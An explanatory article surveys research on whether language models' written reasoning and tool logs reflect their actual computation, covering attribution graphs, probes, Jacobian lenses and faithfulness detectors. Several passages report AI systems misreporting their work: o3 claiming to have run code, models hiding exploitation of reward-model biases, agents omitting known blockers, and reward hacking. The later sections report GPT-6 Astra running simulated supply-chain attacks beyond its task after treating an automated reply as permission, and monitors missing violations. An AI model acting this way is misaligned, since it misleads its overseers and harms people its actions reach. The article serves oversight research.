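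METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) questions whether a chain of thought should have to report every influence on the answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asks whether the text contains enough for developers to monitor a model in practice, which is a much weaker requirement. It suggests treating the text mainly as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, and only secondarily as a story about its thinking. Its researchers gave models questions that were infeasible without a clue and checked whether an automated monitor could tell when a model had used the clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the monitor could almost always tell from the text.

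Written reasoning tends to be more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Most of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test need no such reasoning, since a model can follow a professor's advice without working anything out. Their percentages therefore imply less about a model that plans something complicated and needs somewhere to work through the steps. METR's result offers no reassurance about influences that need no steps, such as a user's stated opinion or a leaning towards "no", and these are the influences that the written reasoning omitted in the hint tests and the reversed questions.

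## What do activations show that the text does not?

With hint tests and edits to the reasoning, researchers infer the computation from changes in what the model writes. If they have the weights, they can also examine the activations. The best-known mismatch between text and computation found this way involves a simple sum.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, gets from 36 + 59 to 95 when it has to answer at once. Two paths ran side by side:

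```
36 + 59 --> "about 36 plus about 60" ---> "sum is near 92" ---+

+--> 95
36 + 59 --> "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" -> "sum ends in 5" ----+
```

The upper path estimates the size of the sum, and the lower one finds its last digit from what is effectively a memorised addition table. Neither gives the answer alone, but together the traced paths give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to the estimate of 92, without any step that carries a one.

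Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had done the sum. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the computation again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before behind the answer, 95. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe sums by imitating descriptions in its training data, but learned to do sums through a different process, the adjustment of its weights, so its descriptions need not match its computation.

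The model gave this explanation after answering. If it had first written out the ones, the carry and the tens, it could have used those digits to reach the answer, and the same description might have been accurate. The example shows that a model can misdescribe what it did in a single pass, even for a skill it has mastered, but it doesn't show that arithmetic written out before the answer is a false account of the computation.

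The lookup for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that gives a reader no reason to suspect addition. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this lookup with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

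### How to trace a computation

Researchers can't read such paths directly from the network's neurons, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a replacement model, a method their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes. They trained 30 million artificial units, called features, to reproduce what the second block of each layer computes. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

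For a given prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the replacement model differs from the original model, copy the original's attention patterns, and calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones. The result is an attribution graph, in which nodes are features and arrows are influences. They then prune the weak parts and group related features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the links in the graph need testing in the original network. For a prompt requesting the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California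 features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that certain predicted effects appear there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento. They also found arrows going directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a direct association alongside the two-step route.

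### Carried out, made up, worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three examples of written reasoning. In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it taking the square root of 64. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, the model still got 8 every time.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing, although the method could have missed a computation that influenced the guess.

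In the last case, the model had to compute the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The true value, in radians, is about 0.755. Suppressing any of the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

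In the text, all three look like ordinary steps in a calculation. A hint test might catch the backwards reasoning but not the false claim of using a calculator, because that prompt contained no hint. The graph also shows how the user's answer got into the reasoning, which a hint test can't show. The graph doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because the method treats attention patterns as given.

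Activations can also reveal plans and goals. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different second line, ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

In a more worrying case, they studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the scoring models used for training, and to hide that it did so. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. One of the biases favoured poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability that the model would add such a rhyme fell from about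 48% to 12%. Here the activations contained information that training had taught the model to leave out of its text, though the researchers already knew what to look for.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of the mechanism. The graphs also leave out attention, so they can show the wrong direction for an effect. In one experiment, the model had been tricked into starting an answer to a harmful request, and the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence. The model mostly refused outright when attention patterns were frozen, but went on complying when they were free to respond. The published cases are best read as proof that written reasoning can differ from the model's computation, and they don't measure how often the reasoning is false.

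### Answers that are readable before the writing ends

Probes need much less work per prompt than attribution graphs. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations, such as which of four options the model eventually chose. Researchers train it on activations from many texts, each labeled with the fact, and can then apply it to every position in a new text.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when a model's final answer becomes readable. They studied DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and on GPQA-Diamond, the harder part of GPQA. Linear probes, which look at the activation vector of one token, did little better than chance. Attention probes succeeded. In its simplest form, such a probe takes a weighted average of the vectors $h_t$ for all tokens so far and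 classifies the average:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}.$$

Training sets $W$ and $q$, so the probe learns which tokens to look at as well as what to read from them.

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an answer, as Lanham and colleagues had done. They also used a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the reasoning in the same partial text had reached an answer.

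On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start, while the monitor did as well only later. In 215 of 522 R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option as soon as the prompt ended, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

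Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it as the difference between the slopes of two accuracy curves, one for the probe or forced answers and one for the monitor. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the whole chain of thought, while the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, and the score is 0.50. The real scores were:

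| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| DeepSeek R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between recall questions and hard science is clear for R1. It is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose GPQA score is about half its MMLU score. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score exactly zero, so a score near zero doesn't mean there was no gap.

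Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues ran the same MMLU questions on smaller models distilled from R1. Probes were less able to read the answer from these models' activations at the start of the reasoning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Du and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen3 models without looking at activations. Nearly every response to the hard AIME competition problems contained at least one consequential step, while responses to school mathematics more often had none. Forcing a model to answer is better evidence that it no longer needs the text than resampling, which lets it keep writing.

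The word "performative" suggests a show for the reader, which goes beyond the evidence. The monitor looked for a stated commitment to an answer, and a text that checks each option in turn contains none until the end, even if the checking is real. In the Python question that Boppana and colleagues describe, the check worked. R1's probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2, but at step 38 the text turned to Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to a different answer. The MMLU results do show that the text often gives no sign of how confident the model already is.

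Boppana and colleagues also examined steps where the text backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. They write in their abstract that these occur almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts. The contrast is weaker in their figures for R1 on MMLU, with 2.0 such steps per 100 in the steadily confident responses and 4.5 per 100 in the rest. The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the written change tended to come before the internal one.

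The probe can be used to stop a model once it has its answer. With a 95% confidence threshold, R1 kept 97% of its MMLU performance and used 68% fewer tokens. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% of its performance and used half as many tokens. (The savings in the abstract are up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.) Since cutting half of the GPQA-Diamond text lowered performance so little, much of the later text probably confirms an answer that was already unlikely to change, even on these questions.

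### Reading words from the middle layers

A probe can only find what its builders thought to label. Lenses are more open-ended because they turn an activation into a ranked list of words. The oldest kind, the logit lens, takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the step that normally converts the last layer's output into word scores. This often fails in earlier layers, which store information in a different form. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, but that correction is trained to match the model's final output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the tuned lens therefore tends to skip to the final answer and miss the steps in between.

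Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues proposed a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what a middle-layer activation does to later output. If moving the activation by 0.01 in some direction raises the score of "Texas" by 0.03, the slope for "Texas" in that direction is 3. The Jacobian is the table of all such slopes from one vector to another. The J-lens averages it over many prompts, over positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

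$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\ \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at position $t'$. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into word scores, as in the logit lens. For the Dallas prompt, a successful readout would rank "Texas" near the top at some middle layer, though the model writes only "Austin". *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the scores as showing content that the model could put into words, which is different from predicting its next word.

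Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction at each layer. Adding positive amounts of a few of these directions gives an activation in what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) summarises the claim that the J-space has five properties that theorists associate with conscious access in people: verbal report, deliberate modulation, internal reasoning, flexible generalisation and selectivity. Selectivity is the important one for oversight, because if the J-space holds only part of the computation, a monitor that reads it will miss the rest.

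There is good evidence that the directions affect what models write. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a test on 19 open models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's direction halfway through the network made that word the top prediction for 92% to 100% of the 300 words tested. In the other, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52% of the words at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer. But making a model output "Texas" by adding a direction doesn't show that the model was already using "Texas" in its computation. The Dallas experiment comes closer to showing that kind of use, because it altered features that were already active.

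Yan and colleagues examined the average in the formula and found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to close neighbours, and others involve a few hub positions that affect, or draw on, much of the text. A word in the readout may therefore mean only that the model is about to write it. The lens identified intermediate concepts better when they built it from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the most influence. They suggest that the lens fails in early layers because a single matrix of average slopes fits the remaining computation poorly when many layers are left.

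*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the lens's useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly 38% to 92% of the network's depth. One limitation it lists is that the lens works mainly with single tokens. This matters in the addition example because no single token stands for "the sum is somewhere near 92".

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning with the J-lens

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to use the J-lens to sort faithful from unfaithful reasoning. Their method, VERITAS, starts from pairs of chains of thought for the same question, one labeled faithful and one unfaithful. They divide each chain into five equal phases and average the activations $\bar{h}$ at sentence and clause boundaries, separately for each layer $\ell$ and phase $p$. The mean difference across pairs is

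$$\Delta_{\ell,p} = \text{mean}\big(\bar{h}^{\text{faithful}}_{\ell,p} - \bar{h}^{\text{unfaithful}}_{\ell,p}\big).$$

Wang and colleagues use the J-lens to translate this difference into words. For each layer and phase, they keep the few words whose directions lie closest to $\Delta_{\ell,p}$ and call them anchors. They then measure how strongly a new chain's activations align with the anchors, which anchors they align with, where in the network and the text they align, and how the pattern changes from one phase or layer to the next. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, uses these measurements to predict the label.

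Wang and colleagues compare the activations with the written text in an analysis of TruthfulQA that is separate from the classifier. They convert the words of each phase into J-space coordinates and plot them next to the activations. The text and activation paths follow more similar trends in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

The main results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 0.5 however uneven the labels are. With activations from a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, the scores were:

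| Dataset | Chains | Unfaithful | Language-model judge | Answer tracing | Last-token probe | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (planted hints) | 1,016 | 88% | 0.581 | 0.631 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 354 | 23% | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 400 | 32% | 0.606 | 0.709 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 389 | 28% | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.559 | 0.768 |
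| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 161 | 40% | 0.444 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.641 |

Answer tracing uses the model's output probabilities, while the last-token probe uses the activations at the end of the chain. VERITAS came first on all five datasets, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.749. With Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 0.737, and the best alternative reached 0.644. Wang and colleagues report a 16% improvement over activation probes, which is about ten points of balanced accuracy.

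Part of this lead may come from the set-up. According to the paper's appendix, the published VERITAS scores come from whichever configuration had the highest balanced accuracy, whereas the probes used one fixed layer with no search. The judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a strong reader could get from the text. The method is also less accurate on new datasets. A classifier trained on one of the last four datasets and applied unchanged to another kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy. That would reduce an average of 0.72 to about 0.64, leaving roughly two thirds of the margin over guessing.

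A bigger problem is that, for most of the chains, VERITAS had no access to the computation that produced the reasoning. Ten different models wrote the BonaFide chains, and four, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the rest. Wang and colleagues ran these texts through Qwen3 and Llama and recorded the activations there, but rerunning a text recovers the original activations only in the model that wrote it. Anything VERITAS detected in chains written by other models must therefore come from the question and the written words. It may be a good text classifier, but these experiments can't show that it detects a mismatch between a text and the process behind it.

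The labels have a similar weakness. In BonaFide, every chain ends with the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, so the label depends on the text. The anchors that separated the two groups included "text", "provided" and "statement", words one might expect in a chain that discusses supplied information, so VERITAS may be detecting the acknowledgement. For the other four datasets, experts judged the chains by reading them. The experts agreed closely, but Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies, because people can judge plausibility by reading, rather than faithfulness. A detector trained on such labels learns to reproduce the experts' judgments, including any mistakes they share.

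### Decodable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to work out the label. The network may not use that information, or not in the way the label suggests. For example, in 36 + 59 the carry is 1 because 6 and 9 add up to more than 9. A network that represents the 6 and the 9 has enough information to determine the carry, even if it adds by the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced and never carries.

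Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published versions from several stages of training. Linear probes recovered the carries in sums of two, four and six digits about as accurately in one of the two versions Dalton probed as in the other. Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the network. For example, if a column contains 3 and 4 with no incoming carry, the model should write 7. If the intervention makes the model treat the incoming carry as 1, it should write 8 there and leave every other digit unchanged.

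Pushing activations along the probe's direction failed to control the carry. A more complex method, which learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems, produced the right complete answer in 1 of 64 test pairs for the earlier version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one. Dalton also replaced the activations of the eight tokens just before the target column with those from a problem with the opposite carry, which worked in none of 64 pairs.

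The model may still use carries even though the interventions failed. Dalton notes that it might spread the information over many places or store it in a form that these methods can't swap, and that the interventions may have targeted the wrong spots. But the probes, though accurate, clearly didn't locate anything that could be changed to control the sum. The same doubt about whether the model uses what a probe finds applies less strongly to the early answers that Boppana and colleagues read from activations, because forced answering showed that the model could act on them.

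### Sentences about activations

Single words and class labels leave much of the interpretation to the researcher, so some newer methods produce whole sentences. Activation Oracles are language models trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language, such as what the network is about to do or what it has inferred about the user. They can describe ideas that no single token expresses, and researchers don't have to train a new probe for each question.

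The sentences raise the faithfulness problem again, because a language model writes them too. Given activations from the middle of 36 + 59, an oracle might write that the network is carrying the one. It could get this from the activations, or it could detect only that they concern a sum and add what people usually say about sums. The second answer would read just as well, but it would be wrong in the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku's own explanation. A correct answer can also mislead, because if the activations contain the prompt, the oracle can reconstruct it and work out the answer itself, even though the network hadn't done so.

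Comparing the oracle with a model that sees only the text would show how much the activations add. Interventions provide a stricter test. In the Dallas prompt, researchers can replace the Texas features with the California ones, and the network then answers "Sacramento". If the oracle still says that the network represents Texas, it is not reporting the activations that produced the answer.

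## What does a tool trace say about an agent's reasoning?

Reading an agent's activations requires its weights, which the developers of most leading agents do not release. Users usually have only the tool trace and perhaps a summary of the agent's reasoning. The trace seems more reliable than the summary because ordinary software writes it as events happen, and it can settle whether a call happened. It gives only indirect evidence about why the agent made the call and whether the result influenced the answer.

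### Two agents with the same log

Suppose that agents A and B each have to repair `parse_price`, the function that crashes on prices with commas, and that both leave this log:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| run the tests | three failures: could not convert text to a number |
| open `test_prices.py` | three tests, with the strings "1,299.00", "15,000.00" and "2,450.50" |
| edit `prices.py` | the line becomes `return float(text.replace(",", ""))` |
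| run the tests | all tests pass |

Agent A opened the test file to find out which formats the function must accept. Agent B was looking for expected answers to copy into the function, and it removed the commas only because copying three answers would have taken longer. On a task with a single test, A would fix the function again, but B would hard-code the answer. A reader of the log can't tell the two agents apart. If A and B are copies of one model with the same prompt, the difference must appear in their chains of thought, because the same weights and text produce the same activations.

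A log is good evidence that a tool call happened only if the software around the model writes it, because an agent's own list of what it did is generated text like any other. Even then, the log shows only what the software returned, which may not match what happened outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, would attack targets outside its assigned task. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the tool calls were simulated, so the log could record a successful attack on a software project even though the model had no access to a real one.

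A researcher could check whether the test file influenced the edit by going back to the moment when the agent opened it, substituting a file with European prices such as "1.299,00", and letting the agent continue. This takes many runs because models sample their output. If the agent makes the same edit in 48 of 50 runs with the original file and 11 of 50 with the altered one, the contents clearly matter, whereas counts of 48 and 47 would mean they make little difference. Even this experiment might not distinguish A from B, since both could respond to what the file contains.

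### Actions that never happened

Some models describe tool calls that they never made. In April 2025 the non-profit research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. The model could not run code in the test conversations, but it often claimed that it had. When a user asked for a random 512-bit prime number, it gave a number and claimed to have tested it with a program. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

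Some of Transluce's hypotheses apply to any language model. The model may hallucinate, it may go along with a user who assumes that it can run code, or its training may have rewarded answers that only looked convincing. Other hypotheses concern reasoning models, in which Transluce found the behaviour more often. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for saying that it can't do something. The model also couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had obtained a number, it could only produce a plausible explanation.

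Anyone with the log can catch this kind of invention at once, because the log contains no call, but the log doesn't show whether the model was confused or deceptive. Halstead and Westover studied a similar behaviour in o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, by asking it for the result of a piece of code and insisting that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. Models sometimes claim to have completed such tasks when they can't do them, and without written reasoning it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a wish to please or deliberate deception. Halstead and Westover report that, for certain difficult requests, the chain of thought frequently shows that the deception is intentional. They think this deception may be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering, though they also suggest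 other hypotheses.

A chain of thought that contains a plan to pretend is fairly strong evidence of deception, because it is hard to see why a model would write one otherwise. The absence of such a plan is not strong evidence of honesty, because a model that omits a hint from its reasoning can also omit a plan to pretend.

OpenAI now reports tests for such behaviour in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has a section on deception, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests named "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". An agent with a broken search tool can report the failure or make up results, and the log shows what the tool returned.

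The latest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes a different problem in its section on "Blocker Deception". It found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Omissions take more effort to check than false claims. A reader can refute a claim that an agent ran the tests by searching the log for the call, but noticing a missing obstacle requires reading through the log and working out what the report should have mentioned.

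### Calls that a model needed and did not make

A log doesn't record calls that the agent should have made but didn't. To count these missing calls, researchers need to know when a tool was necessary, which depends on the model, because a multiplication that one model always gets right may be too hard for another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore defined necessity by each model's own performance. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that question if any of the ten answers was wrong.

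This is a strict standard. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only a $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ chance of answering it correctly all ten times, so the test would label a tool as needed in the other 40% of cases. The definition also doesn't account for whether the tool would have helped.

Cheng and colleagues then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and recorded whether they made a call. They count a mismatch when a model needs the tool and doesn't call it, or calls it without needing it. The call rates here follow from their counts:

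| Model | Arithmetic: calls when needed | Arithmetic: calls when not needed | Arithmetic: mismatch | TruthfulQA: calls when needed | TruthfulQA: calls when not needed | TruthfulQA: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

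On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B erred mostly by calling the calculator when it didn't need it, while the other three models erred mostly by not calling it when they did. In seven of the eight combinations, a model that never called a tool would have had a lower mismatch rate. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the rate would have been 14.5%. The measure treats both errors as equally bad, although an unnecessary call wastes a little time and a missing one may lead to a wrong answer.

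An agent may call a calculator even when it can do the sum reliably itself, so a logged call doesn't show that it needed the tool. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator in only 22% of the cases where it called it. Llama-3.2-3B needed it for 52% of all the problems, but for only 47% of those where it called it, so a call was slight evidence that the model could have managed without it.

### Where the failure arises

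A model might fail to call a tool it needs because its activations don't contain information about that need, or because they do but the information doesn't affect its decision. Cheng and colleagues tried to separate these cases with two linear probes, one that predicts whether the model needs the tool and one that predicts whether it will call it. They trained both on activations from every layer at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, and tested them on a held-out 30% of the questions.

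They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing, even when one label is much more common than the other:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - s\,p}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of questions where the true label is "yes", $p$ is the share where the probe predicts "yes", and $b$ is the share where both are "yes". On arithmetic, the probe for need scored above 0.4 across many middle and late layers for most models, but it did so in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. The probe for calling scored 0.4 or more across large parts of nearly every model. If we treat the models' actual calls on arithmetic as predictions of need, the same formula gives 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and −0.07 for Llama-3.2-3B. Probes on the activations thus predicted need better than the models' calls did.

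Cheng and colleagues compared the directions in activation space defined by their linear probes for need and for calling. In the Qwen models on arithmetic, the two directions overlapped at some intermediate positions. They were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the network is about to choose the first token of its response. Cheng and colleagues think this is why the information about need doesn't reach the decision. But the angle may partly reflect the model's behaviour rather than explain it. If need and calling are almost uncorrelated, there is little reason to expect two probes trained to predict them to find the same direction.

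They also followed individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, treating the need probe's output at the last token and last layer as the model's judgement. In most of the mismatches, the judgement was correct but the action contradicted it, which they call the knowing-doing gap. Many of these contradictions occurred on questions where the probe's prediction was almost certain.

Their attempt at a remedy gives another check on this result. On held-out questions, they forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise, so any mismatch that remained was an error by the probe:

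| Model and questions | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the probe was wrong on 9.4% of questions, so wrong judgements can explain at most 9.4 of the 41.6 points of mismatch. At least 32 points, or 77% of the total, must come from cases where the probe was right and the action was wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of 61% for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic. On TruthfulQA the minimums are only 35% and 45%, so the claim that most failures arise after the judgement depends more there on tracing individual questions.

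It is less clear that the models "know" they need a tool, because a network may not use what a probe can read from it, as with the carries in Dalton's sums. On arithmetic, the probe could be relying on the length of the expression or the number of digits, which the network has to represent to attempt the problem. Cheng and colleagues note that arithmetic problems show their difficulty on the surface and factual questions mostly don't, and they give this as a likely reason why the probe worked better on arithmetic. If the network never uses these surface features to judge whether it needs a calculator, then the model has no judgement to ignore, and the gap is between the information it contains and what it does. A researcher could test this by pushing the activations along the need direction and checking whether the model then calls the tool.

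All four models in the main experiments have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the mismatch rates are probably weak evidence about current commercial agents. However, Cheng and colleagues report the same separation between the two directions in much larger models.

### Citations added to a finished answer

Agents that search for documents often cite them in their answers. The log shows which documents the agent retrieved, so a reader can catch a citation to one it never retrieved. But a citation also suggests that the agent got the statement from that document, which retrieval alone doesn't show.

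*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model is given retrieved documents to answer from. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and one of the retrieved documents contains the answer. A model might take "Berlin" from the document and cite it, or it might answer from what it learned in training and then cite the document because it gives the same answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer, the citation and the log would be identical in both cases.

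They tested for it with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents, using questions that people had typed into a search engine. After the model answered with citations, they took a short statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that statement. They then asked the same question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document. A few words without context don't support a claim, so a citation would suggest that the model was matching words.

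The original statement reappeared in the new answer in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant without citing it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is too broad. The 57% is how often documents altered to attract a citation received one, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document about penguins might also come close to supporting the statement once it contains the words "Emperor penguin". The lower figure of 12%, for random documents, is cleaner evidence. The recommended prompt may also have contributed, because it made the model finish an answer without citations and then write a version with them, although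 the model had seen the documents before it wrote the answer.

The obvious way to test whether a document influenced an answer is to change the document. Suppose it now names Bonn as the capital. If the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the document, the citation is wrong. If the model answers "Berlin" and drops the citation, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may never have used the document, or it may have relied on the original version and rejected the altered one for contradicting what it had learned. Wallat and colleagues allow for this by defining faithfulness so that a model may respond to altered evidence by turning to other documents or to its memory. They also acknowledge that their test assumes that adding irrelevant text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

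### Adding the chain of thought to the log

Since the log doesn't establish the agent's reasons, it seems sensible to give a monitor the chain of thought as well. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues did this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, checking o3-mini's work on coding tasks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its objective instead of doing the task as intended. A monitoring model that read the chain of thought could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini.

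AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate what reasoning text can add to a tool trace. With the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this reply as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The log of such a run contains a request, a reply and an attack, so a charitable reader who saw only the log might conclude that the model had misunderstood the reply. Financial Express reports that AISI also found the model often recognised the limits of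 its task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. The log alone would have been compatible with an honest mistake about those limits.

Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help it catch violations. Exame (2026) reports that in another AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the action log and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the difference.

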